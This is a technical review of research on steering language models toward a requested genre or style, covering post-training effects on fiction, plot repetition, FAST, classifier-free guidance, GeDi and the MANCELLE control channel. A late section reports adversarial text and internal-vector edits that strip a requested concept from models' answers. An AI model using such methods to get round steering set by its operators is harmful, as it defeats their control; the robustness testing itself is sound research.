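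Two samples of human texts from the same register were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were farther than that from human texts in every register. The distances were especially large for conversation, at many times the human baseline, and smaller for how-to articles. Qwen models came closest to human texts for conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest for academic and how-to writing.

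Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. The exception was the smallest Llama model, whose distance fell sharply for stories and news, though for conversation one example worked better than two or three. Rewording the prompt changed the distances but not the order of the models, although Nieth and colleagues checked this only for conversation.

The published story template began the model's answer with "Certainly, here is my answer:". This phrase is typical of an assistant, so it may have put the models at a disadvantage by encouraging the style the test was meant to detect.

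Instructions with little detail can also lower the overall quality of the writing. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set 1,302 Chinese writing tasks in 12 genres. OpenAI's GPT models did well when filling gaps in an existing text, but their scores dropped drastically when the input contained little information. The most open tasks gave only a genre, a topic, a one-sentence summary and a length. The scores covered content, format and general impression, so they don't show how much of the drop was due to genre.

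### What post-training does to fiction

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced the change in style across four versions of OLMo, an openly documented model with 32 billion parameters. The first version had only pre-training. The other three came from successive stages of post-training, in which the model learned from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from tasks with checkable solutions.

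The models continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a set of writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Each story was cut at four points, and each model wrote five continuations from every cut. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
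| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Unevenness of theme is the standard deviation of the changes in meaning between neighbouring sentences, divided by their average. A text that describes a kitchen for a page and then switches to a funeral scores high. The final model's changes were slightly larger on average than those in the human texts, but more regular.

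Comparing the three sources provides evidence about adherence, whereas the drop in variation between stories concerns only diversity. Human stories from different sources were up to 0.61 apart in style, while the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. The difference between sources in how often sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity shrank from 17.8 percentage points among the human stories to 3.3 among the continuations. So the model wrote in nearly the same way whether it was continuing a story from a literary magazine or a public website.

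Li and colleagues give two reasons to reject the idea that post-training merely calms an overwrought draft, as an editor would. The stronger is that professional editing produced the *New Yorker* stories, and those are the ones whose style and emotion the model failed most clearly to match. They also say that the final model overshot, ending up farther from human levels of emotion than the base model, but their own figures don't support this. For conflict, the final model was 12.5 points from the human level and the base model was 27 points away. For surprise and curiosity, the gaps were 8 and 12 points, and for neutral sentences they were equal.

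The three sources are not genres such as horror or romance, which Li and colleagues did not test. They also gave the base model only the story but gave the others a chat instruction, so part of the first change may come from the prompt. In three other model families, the instruction-tuned versions also expressed less conflict, surprise and curiosity than the base versions for all three sources.

### Ten good horror stories that are all the same

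A model could write an acceptable horror story every time but keep repeating the same plot. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in Chinese web fiction in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*. They adapted folklorist Vladimir Propp's list for Russian folktales to derive 34 plot units, such as "a prohibition is imposed on the hero", from 100 popular novels in five genres: fantasy, romance, time travel, urban fiction and xianxia (stories of heroes who seek immortality).

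They then gave three models the same opening and collected five continuations from each, which they labelled by plot unit. The five from Doubao, a Chinese model, followed only two sequences. Three of them went from an opening scene to bad news, new information, a fight, a benefactor, the hero's reaction and a gain in power. DeepSeek's continuations varied more but mostly ended with the outcome of a battle.

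This finding is about diversity. A fight followed by a gain in power is also common in the human novels, so a continuation with that plot may fit its genre very well. Because the best models identified only 36% of plot units correctly, Ma and colleagues conclude that models don't understand them. But that test used two short passages containing ten units, and a model can write a convincing betrayal without correctly applying the researchers' label to it. The study included no human continuations of the same opening, so it is unclear how much human writers would have varied.

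*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) did include human stories. For each story, written from one of 44 writing-forum prompts, an automatic method chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two came from the same model as the original, the method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When a human story was compared with another human story and a model's, the method chose the human one only 30.8% of the time. These results also don't show whether the models' stories suited the prompts.

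### Genre with a second condition

Users often want a genre and another quality, such as a funny horror story or a formal thriller. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of style qualities. They asked for each quality at five levels, from 0 to 4, in stories, arguments and descriptions of data. They then ranked the texts using pairwise comparisons by GPT-4.1.

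They measured success by the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order. A perfect order scores 1, an order with two neighbouring levels out of five swapped scores 0.9, and a random order averages 0. The table shows the scores for 75 story openings. In the "with" columns, the level of the second quality varied at random.

| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness | Formality alone | Formality with assertiveness |
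|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The second condition lowered every score, but by very different amounts. Llama lost most of its control over humour, while Qwen lost almost none, so the title's "not both" is too strong for Qwen. Clarity scores fell the most, perhaps because politeness often adds words.

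The correlation measures whether level 4 is funnier than level 3, but even a perfect score doesn't mean that the text is funny. Also, none of the six qualities was a genre. The results suggest that after adding a touch of comedy to a horror story, it is worth checking both the horror and the comedy, even if the model handles each one well alone.

### When a departure from the average is not a failure

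Much of this evidence treats human texts as the target, and one objection is that genres have no sharp boundaries. To get usable categories, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* started from the labels of 10,634 books on Goodreads and merged any two genres when at least 20% of the books with either label had both. Mystery and thriller became one category. The paper treated humour as a tone that any genre can have, so a comic ghost story still counts as horror. A classifier that has to choose between comedy and horror would mark some of those stories as failures.

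Labels from different collections may not match. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) compares the tension in *New Yorker* stories with that in stories by models. The magazine's stories had labels such as "Family" and "Love", while the models' had labels such as "epistolary" and "folk horror". Only five of the magazine's stories could be paired with the models' horror stories, which was too few for a comparison.

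Human writers also vary within a genre, and even within a text. In Milička and colleagues' English collection, the later parts of the human texts were noticeably more informational than the openings. One story far from its genre's average is therefore weak evidence of failure to match the genre. But this kind of variation should scatter texts in all directions, whereas instruction-tuned models mostly shift the same way, by more than human samples differ from one another. If a model's stories all lean toward report-like prose, that is stronger evidence of failure.

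Readers may still like the result. D K and Hatzel cite studies in which evaluators often preferred stories by recent models to human ones. For their benchmark, Feng and colleagues had experts choose the best of four texts for each task, one by a professional writer and three by models. The experts chose a model's text in 137 of 1,302 cases (10.5%). Those models are now old, and the experts were judging quality rather than fit to the genre.

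Counts of verbs and pronouns can't show whether a departure from the usual register makes a horror story better or worse. Judging that requires readers who know which genre the writer requested and who say separately whether the story belongs to it and whether they enjoyed it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nieth and colleagues asked readers to judge their texts this way.

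## Why the surrounding text can override a tag, and three repairs

Suppose a user types "Genre: horror" and then pastes in the opening of a love story. The tag and the opening are both evidence about what comes next, but they conflict. If the model continues the love story, the text has overridden the tag.

### Tag and text as competing evidence

In an invented training collection, half of the stories are horror and half are romance, and the tags are right 90% of the time. A horror tag by itself then makes horror nine times as likely as romance. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor for each sentence $s_i$ of the opening:

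$$\frac{P(\text{horror} \mid \text{tag}, s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\text{romance} \mid \text{tag}, s_1,\dots,s_n)} = 9 \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{horror})}{P(s_i \mid \text{romance})}$$

If each sentence is three times as likely in a romance as in the other genre, it multiplies the odds by 1/3. After two such sentences the odds are 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so the two genres are equally likely. After four, romance is nine times as likely, so continuing with romance is the best prediction the model's training data allows.

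A more reliable tag only delays the point at which the surrounding text outweighs it. If tags are right 99% of the time, the odds become even after a little over four sentences, and at 99.9%, after a little over six. The odds shift more slowly in a real story because neighbouring sentences repeat much of the same evidence, but a prompt can run to hundreds of sentences with only one line for the tag.

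If the horror tag was always right in training, romance has a probability of zero under it, and no amount of text can raise that. The opening can still shape the story, since a horror story may begin with a love scene and take a page to turn frightening, but it shouldn't turn the story into a romance. So if text overrides a tag, either the labels were noisy or the model hasn't fully learned what the tag means.

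Noisy labels are common, for instance when a library catalogue supplies one genre for a whole book.

Incomplete learning can happen because the text usually agrees with the tag, which then does little to lower the training loss. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, prove how much a model can gain by using a control signal. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ the text to come and $c$ the signal, the lowest achievable loss falls by

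$$I(y; c \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, c)$$

$H$ is the average uncertainty about $y$ that remains once we know what is to the right of the bar. The gain is therefore the information in the signal that the text doesn't already supply. Suppose the signal is a tag for one of two equally common genres. If the opening gives no hint of the genre, the tag can add up to one bit of information. If every opening makes one genre 95% likely, the tag can add at most 0.29 bits. The training data then contains few examples in which the tag is right and the text is misleading, so the model has little opportunity to learn to follow the tag when the two conflict.

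### Repairing the training data

Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned a small BART model, now old, on three tasks with a tag in front of the input:

- writing a headline for a news article, with a tag for "short" or "long" and the boundary at 55 characters
- writing the next sentence of a meta-review, which sums up the peer reviews of a research paper, with a tag for one of nine purposes, such as "strength" or "weakness"
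- writing a search advertisement for a web page, with a tag for one of nine approaches, such as "price" or "location"

For each test input, they generated a text with every possible tag. They then compared the tag that matched the original human-written text with the tags that didn't:

| Task | Success with the matching tag | Success with a mismatched tag |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 89.6% | 64.1% |
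| Meta-reviews | 90% | 75% |
| Advertisements | 76% | 65% |

The headline tag clearly had an effect. A model that ignored it would write the same headline with either tag, and since one headline can't be both short and long, its two success rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 153.7%. The article also had a large effect. Noisy labels can't explain this, because the length tags came from an exact character count, so the failure must come from incomplete learning. Noise may have contributed in the advertisements, whose training tags came from an imperfect classifier.

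The articles contained hints about headline length. A classifier given only the article predicted the length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "long". Words such as "saildrone" tended to appear with short headlines and "usa today" with long ones. In the other tasks, travel companies mostly advertised their location, and papers with good review scores were more likely to get a sentence about their strengths.

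Chai and colleagues tried two ways to remove these hints. One was resampling, which draws rare combinations of input and tag more often. Each example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{p(c \mid x)}$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is a classifier's estimate of how likely the tag is, given the input. Suppose 90 of 100 articles about pets have short headlines and 10 have long ones. The short group's total weight is 90/0.9 = 100, and the long group's is 10/0.1 = 100. In the resampled data, the subject of pets no longer reveals the length, so the model has to use the tag.

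The drawback is that the model may memorise the ten rare articles, because each now appears nine times as often as each of the others. Resampling also makes labelling mistakes more frequent, because mislabelled examples tend to look rare.

The other method, FAST (short for "feedback aware self-training"), creates the missing combinations:

1. Train a model on the tagged examples in the usual way.
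2. For every input, use this model to generate a text for each tag that the original text doesn't match.
3. Check each new text with a rule or classifier, and discard it if it lacks the requested property.
4. Add the remaining texts to the original examples and train again.

An article with a long headline can now appear a second time with a short one. These additions are counterfactual examples, because they show what the text might have been under a different tag. The table gives the success rate over all tags, matching and mismatched:

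| Training data | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Resampling helped little, and its result for meta-reviews has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Repeated examples seem to be part of the problem. When Chai and colleagues used the same weights to choose 10,000 headline examples without repeats, success was 2.3 points higher than with 10,000 chosen at random.

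FAST depends heavily on its filter, which discarded 38% of the new headlines, 25% of the new meta-review sentences and 40% of the new advertisements. Without the filter, success rates fell by 9, 7 and 12 points respectively, and the success rate for headlines dropped to 73%, below that of the original model. The original model often fails when given mismatched tags, so many of its unfiltered texts don't match their tags, and training on them adds noise to the labels.

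For meta-reviews and advertisements, the classifier that filtered the new examples also scored the final results, which could exaggerate the gain. With a much simpler classifier as the filter, success was still 86.1% for meta-reviews and 76.6% for advertisements. Human judges recognised the requested approach in 52.1% of advertisements from the original model and 58.4% of those from FAST, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 12 when the classifier scored them. They also rated slightly more of the FAST advertisements as good in every respect, 94.1% against 92.8%. Chai and colleagues give separate figures for mismatched tags only for the original model, so it isn't clear how much FAST narrowed the gap between matched and mismatched tags.

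In the advertising task, FAST took 85 hours of training instead of 30, but the finished model ran just as fast. The same method could work for genre: a developer could take romance openings, generate horror continuations, keep those a classifier labels as horror, and train on them. This requires a first model that succeeds at least sometimes. FAST still performed poorly on one meta-review category that had only 24 original examples.

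The requested property also has to be possible for every input. One meta-review tag specifies a sentence about the authors' reply to their reviewers, and if the input mentions no reply, the model may invent one. This is less of a problem in fiction, since almost any opening can lead to a horror story.

The classifier in the filter can itself rely on misleading cues. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a toxicity classifier trained on forum posts. If toxic posts tend to contain grammatical errors, the classifier may treat good grammar as a sign of harmless text and accept a well-written insult from a language model. A horror classifier trained on amateur stories could go wrong in the same way.

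Their remedy is to divide the training texts into groups in which such hints differ, for example by website, and to favour classifiers that work well in every group. If the hints are unknown, a developer can scramble the word order of every text and train a classifier on the scrambled texts. When the property depends on word order, this classifier can predict it only from superficial hints, so the developer can use its predictions to form the groups. In their experiments, classifiers trained across such groups performed better when a hint stopped being reliable.

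### Amplifying the tag during decoding

A user who can't retrain the model can still amplify the tag during decoding, as Fan and colleagues did in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. For a possible next token $y$ and a tag $c$, the rule is:

$$\log \hat{p}(y \mid x, c) = \log p(y \mid x) + g\,\big[\log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the change that the tag makes, and $g$ is the strength they called $\gamma$. Suppose the candidates after a romantic opening are "footprints" and "roses". With the horror tag, their probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02. Without it, they are 0.01 and 0.04. The scores, before the decoder rescales them to add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary, are:

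| $g$ | "footprints" | "roses" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tag) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 (ordinary use of the tag) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.005 | 128 to 1 |

The tag makes "footprints" four times as likely and "roses" half as likely, so each step in $g$ multiplies the ratio by eight.

This is the text-generation version of classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) derive it from Bayes' rule in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. The ratio $p(y \mid x, c)/p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability of the tag given the text with the new token added. Guidance therefore counts the evidence from the tag $g$ times and the evidence from the text once. In the example with the 90% reliable tag, two romantic sentences made the genres equally likely. If guidance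 applied directly to genres, $g = 2$ would restore odds of 9 to 1 for horror. Two more romantic sentences would make the odds even again, so a long enough text can still override the tag when $g$ is fixed.

Image models need special training for this method, but most language models don't, because they can already process a text with or without its prompt. Sanchez and colleagues asked GPT4All, an early chat model, to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically. It gave a neutral summary with ordinary decoding, but with $g = 5$ it began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and still explained what had happened. In a blind comparison, people preferred the guided version of this model 75% of the time.

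The method nearly doubles the computation for each token, and setting its strength too high makes the text worse. On arithmetic problems, a small increase in $g$ produced more correct answers and more answers in the required format. At high values, the answers still followed the format, but fewer were correct.

High values of $g$ can also promote very unlikely tokens. Suppose a misplaced word has a probability of 0.00001 with the tag and 0.0000001 without it. The tag makes it 100 times as likely, so at $g = 3$ its score is 0.1, twenty times that of "roses". *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a threshold that rules out any token with a very low probability under the ordinary prompt. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also compares two predictions at each step, one with and one without an optional passage such as a search result. If the two agree, the decoder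 uses the prediction without the passage when the model is confident and the one with the passage when it is unsure.

Amplification can't create an effect that training didn't. If a tag leaves every probability unchanged, the bracket is zero and $g$ makes no difference. Fan and colleagues found some evidence of this. Besides the models they had pre-trained with labels, they steered an ordinary model that had never processed such labels, using the same rule at $g = 1.5$. GPT-4o rated the quality of the continuations from 1 to 10:

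| Prompts and label | Model | No label | Amplified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, topic and format | Pre-trained with labels | 8.01 | 9.07 |
| Health, topic and format | Ordinary | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| History, topic and format | Pre-trained with labels | 5.35 | 7.15 |
| History, topic and format | Ordinary | 5.19 | 6.04 |

The model that had learned the topic-and-format labels gained more from them on both subjects. But the ordinary model did better with an amplified quality score on the history prompts (7.04 against 6.45), perhaps because "Quality Score: 5" already means something in plain English.

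Their mismatched example put the fashion label on a sentence about Julius Caesar's assassination. At normal strength the model followed the text for the length of a sentence, and at $g = 2$ it followed the tag immediately, which fits the evidence account. Fan and colleagues also warn that the adjusted probabilities no longer measure the model's certainty.

### A small model as the guide

GeDi, the method by Krause and colleagues that did well in the comparison of twelve systems, also contrasts two predictions, but they come from a separate, smaller model. This guide has learned two opposite codes, such as horror and romance. At each step, it estimates how likely the text would be to belong to the desired class if a given token came next. The decoder then multiplies the main model's probability by this estimate, raised to a power $\omega$:

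$$p_w(y \mid x, c) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{guide}}(c \mid x, y)^{\omega}$$

Suppose the main model gives "scream" a probability of 0.01 and "kiss" 0.04. At the start of a text, the guide gives "scream" 0.009 under the horror code and 0.001 under the romance code, so the chance that "scream" belongs to horror is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.001) = 90%. The guide gives "kiss" 0.002 under horror and 0.008 under romance, so its chance is 20%. With $\omega = 2$, the scores are 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081 and 0.04 × 0.2² = 0.0016, so "scream" is now about five times as likely as "kiss". Later in the text, the guide's estimate also depends on all the tokens so far. GeDi can also remove the tokens that fit the desired class least.

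The guide needs only two passes, one per code, because each pass gives probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at once. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each word. In Krause and colleagues' tests, generating a token took 0.095 seconds with the guide, 0.060 seconds without it, and 3.1 seconds with PPLM.

To cover several topics, they trained the guide on news texts with a topic word in front. Half of the pairs were correct and had the code "true", and half had a randomly chosen wrong topic and the code "false". The guide thus learned directly from mismatches, which ordinary tag training leaves out. They tested it on openings from news articles, many of which didn't fit the requested topic. People rated relevance from 1 to 5 and quality from 1 to 4:

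| Topic | Relevance, GPT-2 XL alone | Relevance, with GeDi | Quality, alone | Quality, with GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

GPT-2 XL received no topic, so the relevance columns show the guide's full effect, not its advantage over a tag. The guide could steer many texts away from their openings with a small loss in quality. It could also steer toward topics absent from its training, such as "space", but this worked less well with longer prompts, perhaps because a longer text supplies more evidence against a weakly learned topic.

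Chai and colleagues compared FAST with two versions of GeDi. In one, the main model received only the input, and a guide that knew only the tags did the steering. In the other, the main model and the guide both received the tag and the input. The table shows how often each system followed the tag and how much its words overlapped with the human-written text, where a higher score is better:

| System | Headlines: followed | Overlap | Meta-reviews: followed | Overlap | Ads: followed | Overlap |
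|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | 78.0% | 32.6 | 76.5% | 21.4 | 68.1% | 27.8 |
| GeDi, guide without the input | 78.5% | 31.7 | 74.9% | 17.3 | 83.3% | 23.2 |
| GeDi, guide with the input | 82.7% | 32.5 | 83.7% | 19.9 | 77.9% | 27.7 |

GeDi, whose guide does not receive the input, followed the advertising tags more often than FAST's 80.5%, but its overlap fell by more than four points in two of the three tasks. A guide given only "price" can push toward words about prices, whatever the page sells. FAST gives the guide the input, which avoided most of this loss. It kept the overlap at 32.5 for headlines and raised it to 21.9 and 28.1 for the other tasks.

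Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but GeDi was clearly slower. Both versions wrote 8 advertisements per second, while the tagged model and FAST wrote 150. GeDi was slower partly because Chai and colleagues compared all nine tags at every step instead of only two codes.

### A separate channel for the control signal

A tag is the same kind of input as the text around it, so a line such as "Genre: romance" in the middle of a pasted story can act as a second tag. This can happen even in a model that reads from left to right, where later text can't change the tokens of a tag at the front. An alternative is to keep control signals out of the text.

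Researchers tried this with earlier models. Zhang and colleagues describe non-residual prompting, in which a trainable copy of GPT-2 processes the instruction and guides a second, fixed GPT-2. *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer* (2023) adds a component that combines the control information with the text and the main model's output. Castillo and colleagues built the channel into pre-training. The larger version of their model, MANCELLE, has 3 billion parameters.

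In MANCELLE, an encoder processes the control signals and a decoder generates the text. Every decoder layer uses the encoder's output, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. The text can therefore reduce a signal's influence, but it can't change the signal or be mistaken for a new one.

The signals are not genre names. Castillo and colleagues took them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They discarded unclear features and grouped similar ones into 844 units, each with a short description. Training then went as follows:

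1. Cut each document into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, swap the continuation for one from elsewhere in the data.
3. Run each segment separately through Gemma, a Google model, to find out which units are active in it.
4. Give the encoder a varying number of strongly active units as positive signals and some inactive ones as negative signals.
5. Train the decoder to predict the segment from the signals and the preceding text.

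The swaps in step 2, called splicing, serve the same purpose as the counterfactual examples in FAST. After a swap, the preceding text is a poor guide to what follows, so using the signals improves the model's predictions more. In a test with a 400-million-parameter version, splicing increased the effect of the signals by 12.2% at full strength without making the text less fluent.

If the user supplies no signals, MANCELLE predicts the units for the next segment itself. The user can replace these predictions with signals calculated from example texts or from a one-sentence description, but replacing them only partly has little effect. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how clearly a concept appears in the answer, MANCELLE scored 0.27 without steering, 0.37 at half strength and 1.31 at full strength.

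These scores come from pairing each of 100 concepts with ten questions unrelated to it. When the concept was loans and mortgages and the question was why Kobe beef is expensive, MANCELLE at full strength explained the price in terms of "liquidity premiums" and credit risk. A language model scored the answers. Its concept scores matched those of human annotators only 60% of the time, and the annotators matched each other only 54% of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

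Castillo and colleagues compared the separate channel with putting the condition in the prompt. They fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an openly available model of similar size, on the conversations they had written to teach MANCELLE steering. One version received an instruction to include the concept, and the other received a list of attributes with levels, much like a control tag. The instruction version scored 1.61, well above MANCELLE, and the tag-list version scored 1.13. Two much more heavily trained models, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, scored 1.19 and 1.21 with an instruction and no extra fine-tuning. So when the surrounding text didn't oppose the condition, the separate channel had no clear advantage over putting the condition in the prompt of a well-trained model.

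The advantage appeared when the researchers added text that worked against the concept. An automated search produced this text in one test, and a model trained for the purpose wrote it in the other. The table gives the concept scores for 50 of the concepts. The starting scores differ slightly because the researchers ran the two tests separately.

| Model and form of the condition | Before | After automated search | Before | After trained opponent |
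|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, signals from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| MANCELLE, signals from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned, instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.14 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned, tag list | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction | 1.24 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| SmolLM3, instruction | 1.22 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

Unsteered answers score about 0.3, so Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 lost essentially all of the requested concept, though their answers stayed fluent. These models had two conflicting instructions in the same prompt and usually followed the later one. Fine-tuning on steered conversations made Pythia far more resistant, and with an instruction it still had the highest score after the automated search. But against the trained opponent, it scored below MANCELLE with signals from examples.

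It is hard to say how much of this resistance comes from the channel itself. In a stricter comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter MANCELLE and an ordinary model of almost the same size on the same data. MANCELLE scored 1.51, and the ordinary model scored 0.76 with an instruction. But the ordinary model had no control signals in pre-training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of early training with signals from the effect of keeping them apart from the text. The missing test would use a model that received the same signals during pre-training as ordinary tags in front of the text.

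### What the separate channel costs

MANCELLE is a weaker model in other respects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, it scored 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and about 57% for Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, which had more than twenty times as much training text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repetition, since MANCELLE trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. But repetition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because among their smaller models, the 400-million-parameter MANCELLE scored 20.8% on the same test, while the ordinary model trained on the same data scored 30.0%.

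Labelling also takes a lot of computation, because every segment has to go through another language model before training can begin. MANCELLE reused its data, so labelling took only 5% to 10% of the total computation. Without that reuse, labelling would take about half as much computation as pre-training. Adding a source label such as CTRL's takes almost no computation by comparison.

The protection covers only text input. Someone who can change the model's internal values can subtract the concept directly, and this weakened MANCELLE about as much as it weakened models steered by other methods. In another test, optimising the internal vectors that MANCELLE attaches to each input token lowered the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38. Users of a hosted model normally can't do either, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can.

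The channel also has limits for writers. A description meant to keep a concept out tended to bring it in. Reversing the signals for the concept worked much better. The tests covered subjects such as rental services and ecology rather than genres, so they don't show whether the channel can produce the plot and register of a horror story. The 844 units are also far too few to represent individual words, so a request for "lantern" would still have to go in the prompt or the decoder.
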